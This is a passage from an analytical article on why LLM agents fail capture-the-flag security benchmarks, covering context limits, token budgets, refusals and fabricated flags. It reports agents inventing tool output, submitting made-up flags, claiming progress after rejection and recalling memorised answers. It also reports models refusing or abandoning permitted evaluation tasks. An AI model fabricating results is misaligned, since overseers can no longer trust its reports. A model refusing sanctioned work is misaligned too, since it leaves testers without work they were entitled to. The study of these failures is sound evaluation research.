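|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 45% | 58% | 34% |
| Suspended | 30% | 21% | 39% |
| Gave up | 24% | 21% | 28% |
| Failed attempts | 2,866 | 1,365 | 1,501 |

"Suspended" means the attempt stalled because a program, such as a text editor or a Python script with an endless loop, never finished. Lee and colleagues class these as failures of the execution environment rather than of reasoning, but their examples suggest many were both. In cryptography, agents often wrote brute-force searches with no sensible stopping point. In binary exploitation, their scripts waited for output the target never sent, which may mean the exploit had already failed. In forensics, agents timed out while scanning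 disk images and memory dumps, some of them several gigabytes.

Lee and colleagues attribute EnIGMA's high share of cost-limit failures to long exploration. Part of the difference from D-CIPHER arises because fewer EnIGMA attempts were suspended, so more lasted long enough to reach the $3 cost limit. But even among failed attempts that weren't suspended, 74 per cent of EnIGMA's hit the limit, compared with 55 per cent of D-CIPHER's.

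These exit reasons include no category for overflow or overlooking. If an agent forgot a password and spent the rest of its money looking for it, the attempt would count as a cost-limit failure. Wei and colleagues count overflow separately.

### Overlooking what is in the window

Deng and colleagues tested how well three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, follow instructions as their context windows fill. They wrote 50 penetration-testing tasks, such as extracting a password from a tool's output and trying to log in with it. Before each instruction, they inserted realistic logs until the text filled between 10 and 90 per cent of the window.

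Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent until the context window was 40 per cent full. It fell to 78 per cent with the window 60 per cent full and to 61 per cent with it 80 per cent full. Once the window was more than 40 per cent full, 42 per cent of the errors came from ignoring relevant information, 31 per cent from inventing tool output, and 27 per cent from running a plausible but wrong command.

Forty per cent of the context window was about 51,000 tokens for GPT-4o but 400,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Deng and colleagues give one set of accuracy figures for all three models, so the results don't show whether the share of the window or the amount of text matters more. Newer models may also handle long inputs better.

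### Lost passwords, sessions and routes

In a long attack, an agent has to keep track of the passwords, sessions (open logins or shells) and routes (ways to reach one machine through another) it currently has. In the failures that Deng and colleagues attributed to forgetting, the agent typically found login details while exploring but no longer had them when the attack began. It then had to find them again, or it failed to get in.

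Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, describe similar failures in a *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, they found that agents can handle separate stages of an attack but often lose track of credentials, sessions and routes when moving from one to the next.

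Agents also act on outdated information or record a credential under the wrong machine. The reviewers attribute most failures at lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others) to outdated information about the network. Better recall wouldn't fix this, because an agent can remember exactly what it found and still be wrong if a password has since changed or a connection has closed.

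The review cites *PentestEval*, a benchmark that measured a 31 per cent success rate for whole attacks. This doesn't by itself show that agents lose information between stages. An agent with perfect memory that succeeded at each of six independent stages 82 per cent of the time would complete the whole attack only about 30 per cent of the time.

In a test on 40 networks with several machines each, the research system Incalmo reached its targets in 37, while the strongest competing system did so in 3. The gap is far too large to be luck, but the test compared whole systems, so better record-keeping may explain only part of it.

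### What the remedies save and cost

Scaffolds can reduce the amount of text the model has to reread. The table shows how much an agent would process over 50 steps under different arrangements, if each step normally adds 4,000 tokens:

| Arrangement | Longest history (tokens) | Total processed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 200,000 | 5.1 million |
| Cut tool output so that each step adds 2,000 tokens | 100,000 | 2.6 million |
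| Summarise the history in 10,000 tokens when it nears 130,000 | 128,000 | 3.1 million |
| Divide the work among five sub-agents with ten steps each | 40,000 | 1.1 million, plus the planner's share |
| Keep only the last five steps | 20,000 | 1.0 million |

**Truncating output** is the simplest remedy, but it can remove the one line the agent needs. It also extends an attempt less than proportionally, because the total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, halving the text added per step allows 49 steps instead of 34.

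**Summarising the history** lets an attempt continue past the size of the context window. Kassianik and colleagues' scaffold summarised when the window was 90 per cent full. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, summarised at 130,000 tokens in their main experiment, about 65 per cent of the smallest window among their models. Summarising later keeps the original text for longer but leaves the model working in a fuller window. A summary can also omit details such as an exact memory address or the byte order in Countersign, and the agent couldn't tell from the summary that they were missing. The choice of summariser also matters, as it did for DeepRed's judges.

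**Notes in files** remain available after the context is summarized, and they take up few tokens until the agent reads them. But the agent has to write down a fact before knowing whether it will matter, and later remember to look it up. DeepRed's agents rarely wrote facts down, and the agents that Engländer and colleagues tested often left useful files unopened.

With **structured memory**, the scaffold keeps the notes. PentestGPT v2 keeps a database of hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities. Each entry has a timestamp and a link to the point in the attack where the agent found it. At each step, the scaffold gives the model the actions that led to the current point, the facts about the current target, and short summaries of other branches. The scaffold starts compressing less relevant text when the context window is 40 per cent full and removes older history more aggressively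 at 70 per cent.

Deng and colleagues added this memory last, after the better tools and the tree search, and it improved results further on each benchmark. They attribute the extra machine compromised on GOAD to credentials that persisted between stages. They didn't test the memory without the tree search, so the gain might be larger or smaller for an agent without tree search.

A fixed database also has no obvious place for some facts, such as the byte order in Countersign. It doesn't remove the need for a budget, either. On GOAD's fifth machine, PentestGPT v2 identified the right chain of attacks but couldn't carry it out because of token limits. The median GOAD run took 234 model calls and about three hours, and cost $28.50.

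The 111-study review recommends recording where each credential came from, who owns it, which target the agent may try it on and when it expires. It also warns against letting the same model carry out an action and decide whether it worked. These measures would help with forgotten, outdated and misfiled records, but the extra checks would use some of the budget.

**Sub-agents** cost less to run because each starts with a short history. This may be one reason why D-CIPHER, which divides its work this way, hit the cost limit less often than EnIGMA. But information can be lost in the handover. If a planner sends an executor to a login page without the password, the effect is the same as if the password had dropped out of the history. No test on CTF tasks seems to isolate the effect of sub-agents, or of notes in files.

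A larger context window delays overflow, but the agent reprocesses everything in the window at each step. At 4,000 tokens per step, a million-token window lasts 250 steps, and the agent processes about 125 million tokens in filling it. Most attempts would run out of budget before then.

### Does a larger budget help?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested agents with budgets many times larger than usual. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its private tasks, and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Both used scaffolds that helped the models keep track of a long history within a fixed context window. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose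 from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released around November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

The average run cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. The main expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI's results on 71 CTF tasks for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens each, and the scaffold gave feedback on whether the task was complete. Such feedback can inflate scores on tests with guessable answers, because a larger budget also allows more guesses. It probably matters less for CTF tasks, since an agent is unlikely to guess a flag.

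Tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents need thousands of tokens for a task that a skilled person could finish in a minute, and millions for one that would take an hour. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens.

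AISI also estimated each model's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is uncertain because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI gives as 12 hours.

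Kassianik and colleagues found that even small differences in budget can change scores on Cybench. They allowed up to $2.10 per attempt, then worked out from the logs which attempts would still have succeeded with a cap of $0.80. The agents had no information about their budget, so a real $0.80 cap would probably have given similar results.

| Model | Success rate with $0.80 | Success rate with full budget |
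|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained little from the higher spending cap because it had already solved most tasks for less than $0.80. Opus 4.8 gained the most, but it is more expensive, so the lower cap had stopped it after fewer actions. Most models levelled off within about 50 tool calls, whereas DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving tasks after more than 800.

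The strongest models may not need large budgets for today's benchmark tasks. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite with only 2.5 million tokens. Scores this close to 100 per cent leave little room for improvement, so researchers would need harder tasks to measure what these models gain from a larger budget.

### A result that seems to disagree

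*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found almost no benefit from raising the token limit on Cybench from 2.5 million to 5 million. One model reached the 2.5-million limit in 19 per cent of its failed tasks. Another, Model E, reached it in about 81 per cent, yet doubling the budget barely raised its success rate. The paper suggests that Model E wrote too much.

This is compatible with AISI's results, because doubling the budget is a small change on a logarithmic scale. In AISI's example, a model might solve 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 per doubling. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, one doubling would add about two solved tasks, which could easily go unnoticed in a single experiment. The increase from $3 to $5 in *Reveree* was less than one doubling.

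Model E also shows that hitting a limit doesn't mean the limit caused the failure. AISI and Irregular recommend finding the most economical budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

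### Long attempts and hard tasks

Attempts can go wrong early. *Failure as a Process* examined 1,184 failed attempts at general command-line tasks by seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, in runs collected from May 2025 onward. In half of the attempts, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The median attempt was beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. If CTF attempts fail in the same way, much of a long failed attempt is wasted.

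But "beyond recovery" here means only that the agent didn't recover before the attempt ended, so some agents might have found their mistake with a larger budget. The finding that DeepRed's agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps has a similar limitation, because their attempts ended after 60 steps.

Nor does a higher failure rate among long attempts show that length is harmful. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's software-engineering transcripts, the link reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. These invented figures show how that can happen:

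| Tasks | Short attempts that succeeded | Long attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All | 66 of 100 (66%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

In this example, long attempts succeed more often than short ones on both easy and hard tasks, but less often overall because most of them are on hard tasks. The same could easily happen with CTF results, since tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. If the scaffold stopped every long attempt early to save money, it would lose 34 successes, nearly half of them on hard tasks, where short attempts succeeded only twice.

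## Refusing the task and giving up

Some agents stop working well before their budget runs out. They do so for at least three reasons, and a solve rate counts all of them as failures:

| Behaviour | Example on Countersign | Does it show a lack of skill? |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal:** the model, or a filter around it, declines the task because it resembles a real attack | The agent declines before it opens `service.py` | No, because the agent never tried |
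| **Withdrawal:** the agent gradually stops using its tools and writes summaries, apologies or requests for help | After the answer "wrong", the agent recaps its work and asks the user for the right number | Sometimes: it may be out of ideas, or it may expect a person to reply, as in a chat |
| **Reasoned stop:** the agent concludes from evidence that the task can't be done | The agent finds port 4100 closed on several tries and reports that the service is down | Only if the conclusion is wrong |

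OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* distinguishes blocks by system-level guardrails from refusals by the model itself. When a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the result is not evidence of what the model would have done.

### 6,390 transcripts

The most detailed evidence on agents refusing tasks or giving up comes from a transcript study that AISI published in October 2025. AISI ran nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, on 71 private CTF tasks that ranged from novice to expert level. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts.

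Each agent had the five tools described earlier for running code, analysing binaries and submitting flags. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, exceeded its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The system message told the agent to work without user input and to be tenacious.

AISI anonymises the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. The letter stands for the developer, and higher numbers mean newer models. The newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

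The researchers read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, then counted messages and tool calls and searched for telltale phrases. They also had GPT-4.1 check the agents' messages one at a time for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". The scan covered a sample of attempts at ten unsolved and ten solved tasks, and the researchers only spot-checked the results.

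Refusals were most common in B4. About 30 per cent of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95 per cent of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted this text as a flag, and it called the flag-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

**Withdrawal** was typical of A1, B2 and B3. After an initial attempt at a task, they declared it impossible, asked for help, gave the user instructions or summarised their progress. A1 addressed one such message to "My dearest friend" and explained that it had no access to the program files. B2 ended one with "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!" The three models' median message was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On ten tasks that no model solved, these messages became more common as the attempt went on, and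 the agents made fewer tool calls where the messages were long.

On the unsolved tasks in the scan, B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20 to 60 per cent of their messages. All three called a tool in fewer than 75 per cent of their messages. According to AISI's shorter summary of the study, two of them did so in under 50 per cent.

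The two newest models, A4 and B5, made almost none of these statements. But 10 per cent of B5's transcripts contained a stock refusal and 31 per cent contained a usage-policy flag. Both results can be true because the scan covered only some of B5's attempts and may have missed the affected ones. The scan also counted an empty message as containing no such statement, and more than three-quarters of B5's messages had no commentary. The evidence that A4 stayed engaged is stronger, because A4 also called a tool in nearly every message.

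### The automatic "continue" message

The message that AISI's scaffold inserted after any reply without a tool call can help an agent that has only paused. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test of writing whole software projects, GPT-5 left 84.5 per cent of 104 tasks formally unfinished, compared with 1.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. This was often because GPT-5 had stopped to ask whether it should proceed, and an automatic "continue" would have answered that question.

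An agent that has given up may answer the prompt with another farewell, and the scaffold then prompts it again. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history per turn and gives up after 30 turns. Its history is then 60,000 tokens long, and it has processed 930,000 tokens in total. If each farewell and prompt together add 270 tokens, about 25 such exchanges will use up the rest of a 2.5-million-token budget. The farewells fill only a few pages, but the exchanges use 63 per cent of the budget because the model processes the whole history again each time.

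The log of such an attempt would show only that it reached the token limit. GPT-5.3 Codex gave up in 98 per cent of its failures in *Reveree*, so it would have had very different exit reasons in AISI's scaffold. Recording the agent's last use of a shell or Python would make the two kinds of log easier to compare.

The prompts may also make withdrawal worse. AISI notes that they cluttered the models' context windows and may have degraded performance, though it didn't test this. A history full of farewells could make a model more likely to write another, just as repeated commands encourage more repetition.

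### How refusals distort scores

AISI couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it refused to attempt. How much the refusals lowered its score depends on how they were spread across tasks, because AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If B4 had refused three of the ten attempts at every task, a task it could solve 10 per cent of the time would have had a 52 per cent chance of counting as solved, instead of 65 per cent. If it had refused all ten attempts at 30 per cent of the tasks, its score could not have exceeded 70 per cent.

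The refusals were probably concentrated on certain tasks. B4 hardly used the shell or Python on seven of the ten sampled tasks that no model solved.

Refusals have distorted scores even more in tests of newer models. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks and counted refusals as failures. Adding the refused attempts to the successes gives the highest score the model could have had if it had refused nothing:

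| Model | Refused attempts, of 117 | Reported score | Highest possible score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | 100% |

Fable 5's score is no evidence about its skill, because it is consistent with any true success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse, but those tasks may have been unusually easy, so this doesn't show that it would have solved the rest. Sol scored 87.2 per cent in a later run, after the testers' account status had changed.

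Kassianik and colleagues warn that other conditions may also have changed between the runs. Luna's score fell from 79.5 to 72.6 per cent, a drop that fewer refusals can't explain.

Refusals can lower a model's apparent cost as well as its score. Sol cost $0.42 per solved task, the lowest figure in the comparison, mainly because its refused attempts cost so little. Its refusals were specific to attack tasks. It refused none of the questions in a set about investigating a past intrusion, and earned 91.4 per cent of the points.

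The number of refusals depends on what researchers count as one. Kassianik and colleagues ended an attempt as soon as the provider reported a content filter or the agent wrote a message with no tool call that matched a list of phrases expressing apology, inability or policy. Under such a rule, giving up could be misclassified as refusal, for example if an agent wrote that it was unable to reach the server. This misclassification can't explain Fable 5's result, because the model refused before making any tool calls. It is also unlikely to explain many of Sol's refusals, since Sol averaged only 1.4 tool calls per attempt.

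Some products pass a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's own apps passed such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, while its API refused them by default. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a researcher who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

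The testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56 per cent when refusals counted as failures.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because of this switch. Mythos 5, the same model without Fable 5's public safeguards, scores far higher on tasks such as exploit development. So a test of essentially one model could give a score of zero, close to Opus 4.8's, or much higher, depending on the set-up.

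A score meant to show what a public product will do should include its refusals and substitutions, but measuring what the model is capable of requires a test in which refusals are rare. OpenAI (2026) describes an AISI test of GPT-5.6 Sol that began in July 2026 with the cyber classifiers disabled for this purpose, and notes that such tests don't show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Refusals also complicate comparisons with open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards barely affected its tests of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. A ranking that counts refusals as failures can therefore place an open model above a more skilled closed one. In the table above, DeepSeek v4 Flash beats Sol by 77 percentage points, but Sol's later score was slightly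 higher than DeepSeek's.

### When stopping early is right

Whether an agent should stop depends on what else it could do with the budget. Suppose finishing an attempt would cost another $1, and the agent captures one flag for every $3 it spends on other tasks. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in three.

Most CTF benchmarks don't let an agent carry unused budget over to another task, and nearly all their tasks are solvable, so an agent gains nothing by stopping while it has budget left. A high solve rate therefore doesn't show that an agent would abandon a real target at the right time, since a real target may have no flaw the agent can exploit.

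GPT-5.3 Codex shows both sides of this trade-off. It had the lowest solve rate of the nine models that Benkraouda and colleagues tested, but cost only $0.86 per solved task, compared with $2.87 for GPT-5.4. Differences in the models' prices may account for some of the gap. When prompted to persist, Codex solved about seven of 47 tasks it had abandoned. The other 40 or so may have been beyond its ability, in which case stopping saved money.

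Newer models don't always persist longer. GPT-5.4 gave up in 24 per cent of its failures, compared with 2 per cent for the older GPT-5.

These rates don't show whether the models gave up on the right tasks. A better test would include some impossible tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for software repair in *Knowing When to Stop*, adding faults such as read-only source code to solvable tasks. They gave eight models up to 80 steps per attempt. When only outside help could fix the fault, the agents saw enough evidence to know this in 98.6 per cent of attempts, after 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and a third of the attempts used all 80 steps.

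The models differed greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always stopped before the limit, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually reached it.

Giving the agents a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of attempts that exhausted the budget from 34 to 7 per cent. But it also led agents to abandon solvable tasks in ten attempts, nine of them by Terra, because of a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

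Deciding when to stop is harder for CTF agents than for repair agents. Being denied permission is good evidence that a repair agent needs help, but in a CTF task, getting past the denial may be the whole puzzle. An agent that learned to stop at such barriers would give up on many solvable tasks.

Other studies also suggest that agents are poor at judging when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents recognised when a failing source returned useless results but rarely stopped querying it, even after five such results. When they knew their budget, they tended to stop at the deadline.

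In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict their own success. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Predictions made before starting also tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant. An agent that overestimates its chances this much will rarely conclude that it should give up.

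An overconfident agent can also stop too soon because it thinks it has finished. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long software projects, six models used only 24 to 37 per cent of their time in the median failed step. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. This is less of a problem in CTF tasks, where the evaluator rejects a wrong flag and the agent can usually try again.

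Agents also sometimes give up with very little evidence that a task is impossible. *ReproBench* (2026) asked agents to reproduce known security flaws in the software of network devices. Many found the right program but couldn't configure it to run outside the device, and gave up after one or two errors.

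## Fabricated flags and invented output

An agent that has run out of ideas doesn't have to give up. It can also submit a flag that it never found, or describe the result of a command that never ran. Papers often call all of this "hallucination", but on Countersign the word could cover four different things:

| Behaviour | Example on Countersign | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Made-up flag** | The agent submits `flag{countersign_solved}` because it fits the format | Wrong |
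| **Decoy or placeholder** | It submits `flag{not_this_one}`, the dummy flag in `service.py` | Wrong |
| **Recalled flag** | It submits `flag{low_byte_first}` without connecting to the service, because its training data contained a published solution | Correct |
| **Invented tool output** | It writes the service's reply itself and then treats that reply as real | Depends on what it submits |

Only made-up flags and invented output are fabrications. An agent that submits a decoy has misread something real, and a recalled flag is genuine but is not evidence of hacking skill. Agents also sometimes reach a genuine flag by an unintended route, which is a separate problem. In Lee and colleagues' study, for example, an agent read a flag from a public copy of the benchmark.

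### Soliloquizing

In 2024, Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues, who built the EnIGMA scaffold to give agents interactive tools, described "soliloquizing". The model continues past its own command and writes the output it expects, without contacting the target.

An agent can invent command output because a language model writes whatever text is likely to come next. In terminal logs and in the agent's own history, output follows each command, so a plausible result is a likely continuation. The scaffold should take over after the command and run it, but if nothing stops the model, it may write the result itself.

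On Countersign, a single reply from the model could contain an entire imaginary attempt:

1. The model writes a command that connects to port 4100.
2. It writes the service's answer, `d2040000`.
3. It decodes this, lowest byte first, and gets 1,234.
4. It writes a command that sends 1234.
5. It writes the service's next answer, `flag{bytes_in_order}`.
6. It writes a command that submits this flag.

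An agent can invent a whole exchange with a service in a single reply, including the service's output and the flag submission, before any command has run. The result depends on which command the scaffold extracts. If it runs only the first, the real service sends a different number from the one the agent invented, and the agent has a chance to notice the mismatch. If it runs only the last, the evaluator rejects the flag, and the agent may start looking for a mistake in an exchange that never took place.

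The decoding in step 3 is correct, so the reply looks like good work. A person can show that the agent invented `d2040000` by searching the log and finding no tool output that contains it. An LLM judge that sees only a summary can't make this check, and might credit the agent with receiving and decoding a number.

Many scaffolds now use structured tool calls. The model's turn ends once it has written the call, and the result arrives in a separate message that only the scaffold can write. Anything the model invents stays in its own messages, so it can't be mistaken for tool output in the log. But the model can still misreport a result or describe one it never received.

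*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) used a scaffold that returned tool results in separate messages, but its prompt still included rules against fabrication. The prompt required any message with a tool call to contain nothing else, and it prohibited guessing the flag before it appeared in a tool response. There seems to be no published count of soliloquizing before and after scaffolds adopted separate messages, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

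### The joint testing exercise

Some of the most striking examples of invented results come from an exercise by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Europe, Asia, Africa, Australia and Canada. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two openly available models, identified only as E and F. Model E is the one mentioned earlier that kept reaching its token limit. Each model had ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks and each of 79 InterCode-CTF tasks.

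Model E tended to present false results in confident, formal language:

- It announced that the flag was `HTB{f4k3_fl4g_d3c0d3d}`, which was wrong.
- It described hidden text that zsteg, a program that searches images for concealed data, had supposedly revealed. The log later showed that zsteg wasn't installed.
- It stated that a command had produced the SHA-256 value `a390fd2a`. The correct value was `ac73dc29`.
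- It reported that its Python script had successfully reconstructed a flag, but the flag was invalid.

The zsteg case is the clearest fabrication, since a missing program can't produce output. The other cases could have more than one explanation. "HTB" is the prefix for flags from HackTheBox, which supplied some of the Cybench tasks, and "f4k3_fl4g" spells "fake flag". Task authors often use such strings as placeholders, so the model may have copied or adapted one.

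SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a value that looks random. Eight hexadecimal digits allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so a model that doesn't run the calculation has almost no chance of guessing the right one. Seah and colleagues treat the false value as a fabrication. But a real command also gives a completely different hash if its input contains one extra line break, so only the tool output in the log could rule out that the model ran the command on slightly different input.

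Model F guessed more openly. It proposed one flag "as a long shot" and tried `picoCTF{this_is_the_flag}`. Sometimes it kept claiming progress after the system had rejected its answer. In 33 per cent of its attempts, it called a tool that didn't exist, compared with 2 per cent for Model E. Most of those calls were to a tool named "unknown", so the scaffold may have misread them.

Seah and colleagues also give overall hallucination rates:

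| Group of attempts | Share with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Model E | 66% |
| Model F | 76% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| InterCode-CTF | 73% |
| Successful attempts | 48% |
| Failed attempts | 95% |

These figures don't show how often the models made up flags or output. The definition of hallucination covers any factually incorrect, misleading or unjustified information, so a wrong guess about a cipher would count. The report doesn't explain how hallucinations were labelled in the cybersecurity tests, although people annotated them by hand in the other half of the exercise, on fraud and data leaks. The words "command", "flag" and "output" are prominent in its word clouds of language linked to hallucination, but they appear in almost any CTF transcript.

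A separate language-model scan looked only for invented solutions in the InterCode-CTF transcripts and found them in what the report calls "a large minority". This scan comes closer to measuring fabrication, but the report warns that such scans produce both false positives and false negatives.

Length may also explain most of the difference in how often successful and failed attempts contained hallucinations. Successful attempts averaged about 30 messages and failed ones about 135. If every message had the same 2.1 per cent chance of containing a false statement, 47 per cent of 30-message attempts and 94 per cent of 135-message attempts would contain at least one. Those figures almost match the reported ones, so the data don't show that hallucination caused the failures, or even that it was more frequent per message in failed attempts.

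### Do newer models guess less?

In 6,390 transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute, covering models released between February 2024 and May 2025, newer models seemed to make fewer wild guesses. They called the flag-submission tool less often, even though they solved more tasks. Researchers who read sample transcripts also noticed fewer improbable guesses from A4 and B5, the newest model from each developer. B1, its developer's oldest model, used 80 per cent of its tool calls to submit flags.

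The counts are only indirect evidence. B4's 60,000 submissions must be excluded because the model mostly used the tool to submit refusals. B1 often repeated itself, so some of its submissions may be duplicates. A submission can also be an honest error, such as a flag the agent decoded with the wrong key. A model that solves more tasks also has fewer long, hopeless attempts in which to start guessing. The researchers' impression of A4 and B5 avoids some of these problems, but it comes from a small sample of failed transcripts.

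Guessing didn't help the models much. Every transcript had at least two messages from the model, so no model solved a task with a guess in its first message.

False flags remained common in 2026. When Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source hacking agents on web tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, eight produced a false flag on at least one task. Not all of these false claims of success were fabrications. Some agents mistook a string in base64, an encoding that represents data as letters and digits, for the flag. In other cases, the agent's software wrongly treated the task as complete and stopped.

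Peng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in two of the agents, but this didn't eliminate the problem. GPT-5.2 claimed a false flag on the same task in both agents and clearly hallucinated on two more tasks in one of them. The researchers conclude that the weakness is structural rather than specific to one model.

That conclusion seems right, but the "at least one task" threshold treats an agent that produced one false flag in a hundred attempts the same as one that did so every time. The result shows that the problem is widespread among agents, but not how often it occurs. The scaffold could also prevent the early stops by checking each flag with the evaluator before ending the attempt.

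### Recalled flags and worked-out flags

A simple test for fabrication is to check whether the submitted flag ever appeared in tool output. Milner and colleagues' study of six models from 2026 shows why this isn't enough. Of the 1,056 valid flags in their transcripts, 127 first appeared in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers traced the source of each:

| Source of the flag | Number |
|---|---|
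| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 |
| Recalled from training data | 9 |
| Leaked from the attempt's own context | 1 |
| Guessed | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

The simple test would have been wrong about most of these flags, because a model can sometimes solve a puzzle without running anything. In one reverse-engineering task, all six models worked out the flag this way. A rule against giving a flag before it appears in tool output, like the one in the cryptography prompt, would exclude such solutions unless the agent first ran a script to confirm the flag.

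The table includes only valid flags, and a made-up flag is almost never valid. The models may therefore have guessed often, even though the table shows only one lucky guess.

DeepSeek V4 Pro recalled one of the flags in an InterCode-CTF task that asked it to download a program and find the flag in the help text. The agent understood what to do, but every download failed because the machine couldn't find the server's address. It then called the task "well-known" and wrote out the correct flag. Without that remark, a reader might have taken the flag for a guess. If a model recalls a flag but also writes a plausible derivation, even an expert might label the flag as worked out, so the count of nine is probably a minimum.

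To test recall directly, Benkraouda and colleagues gave models the description of each reverse-engineering task in *Reveree*, but no program, files or tools, and asked for the flag. They counted exact matches, as well as partial matches that shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag.

On the 27 picoCTF tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced two flags exactly and matched seven at least partly. GPT-5 partly matched seven and GPT-5.3 Codex five, but neither matched any exactly. On the 61 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, no model matched a flag exactly, and none partly matched more than two.

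The exact matches are strong evidence of memorisation. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because flags often spell out a phrase about the puzzle, and a model can infer part of that phrase without remembering it. For example, someone who knew only that Countersign involved the order of bytes might guess `flag{byte_order}`, which would count as a partial match because the real flag, `flag{low_byte_first}`, also contains "byte".

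The researchers then changed the names or reworded the descriptions of tasks that each model had already solved, and ran the agents again. On picoCTF, the models still solved at least 95 per cent of them. On NYU CTF Bench they lost more:

| Model | Solved NYU tasks lost after renaming | Lost after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 30.0% | 25.0% |

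Benkraouda and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents rely partly on surface cues, but that most of their solutions reflect real analysis. The evidence for real analysis is stronger than the evidence for reliance on surface cues. The test included only tasks that each model had already solved, so bad luck on the second run could only lower its score. If GPT-5 had a 70 per cent chance of solving each of these tasks on any one try, it would have failed about 30 per cent of them on the second run even if nothing had been changed.

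Results in this study varied between runs. Of the cases solved with at least one of four prompts, only 72 per cent were solved with all four. A rerun of the unchanged tasks would have shown how much of the loss was due to chance. The models also lost least on picoCTF, even though they remembered the most there in the recall test. This is probably because most picoCTF tasks are easy enough to solve afresh.

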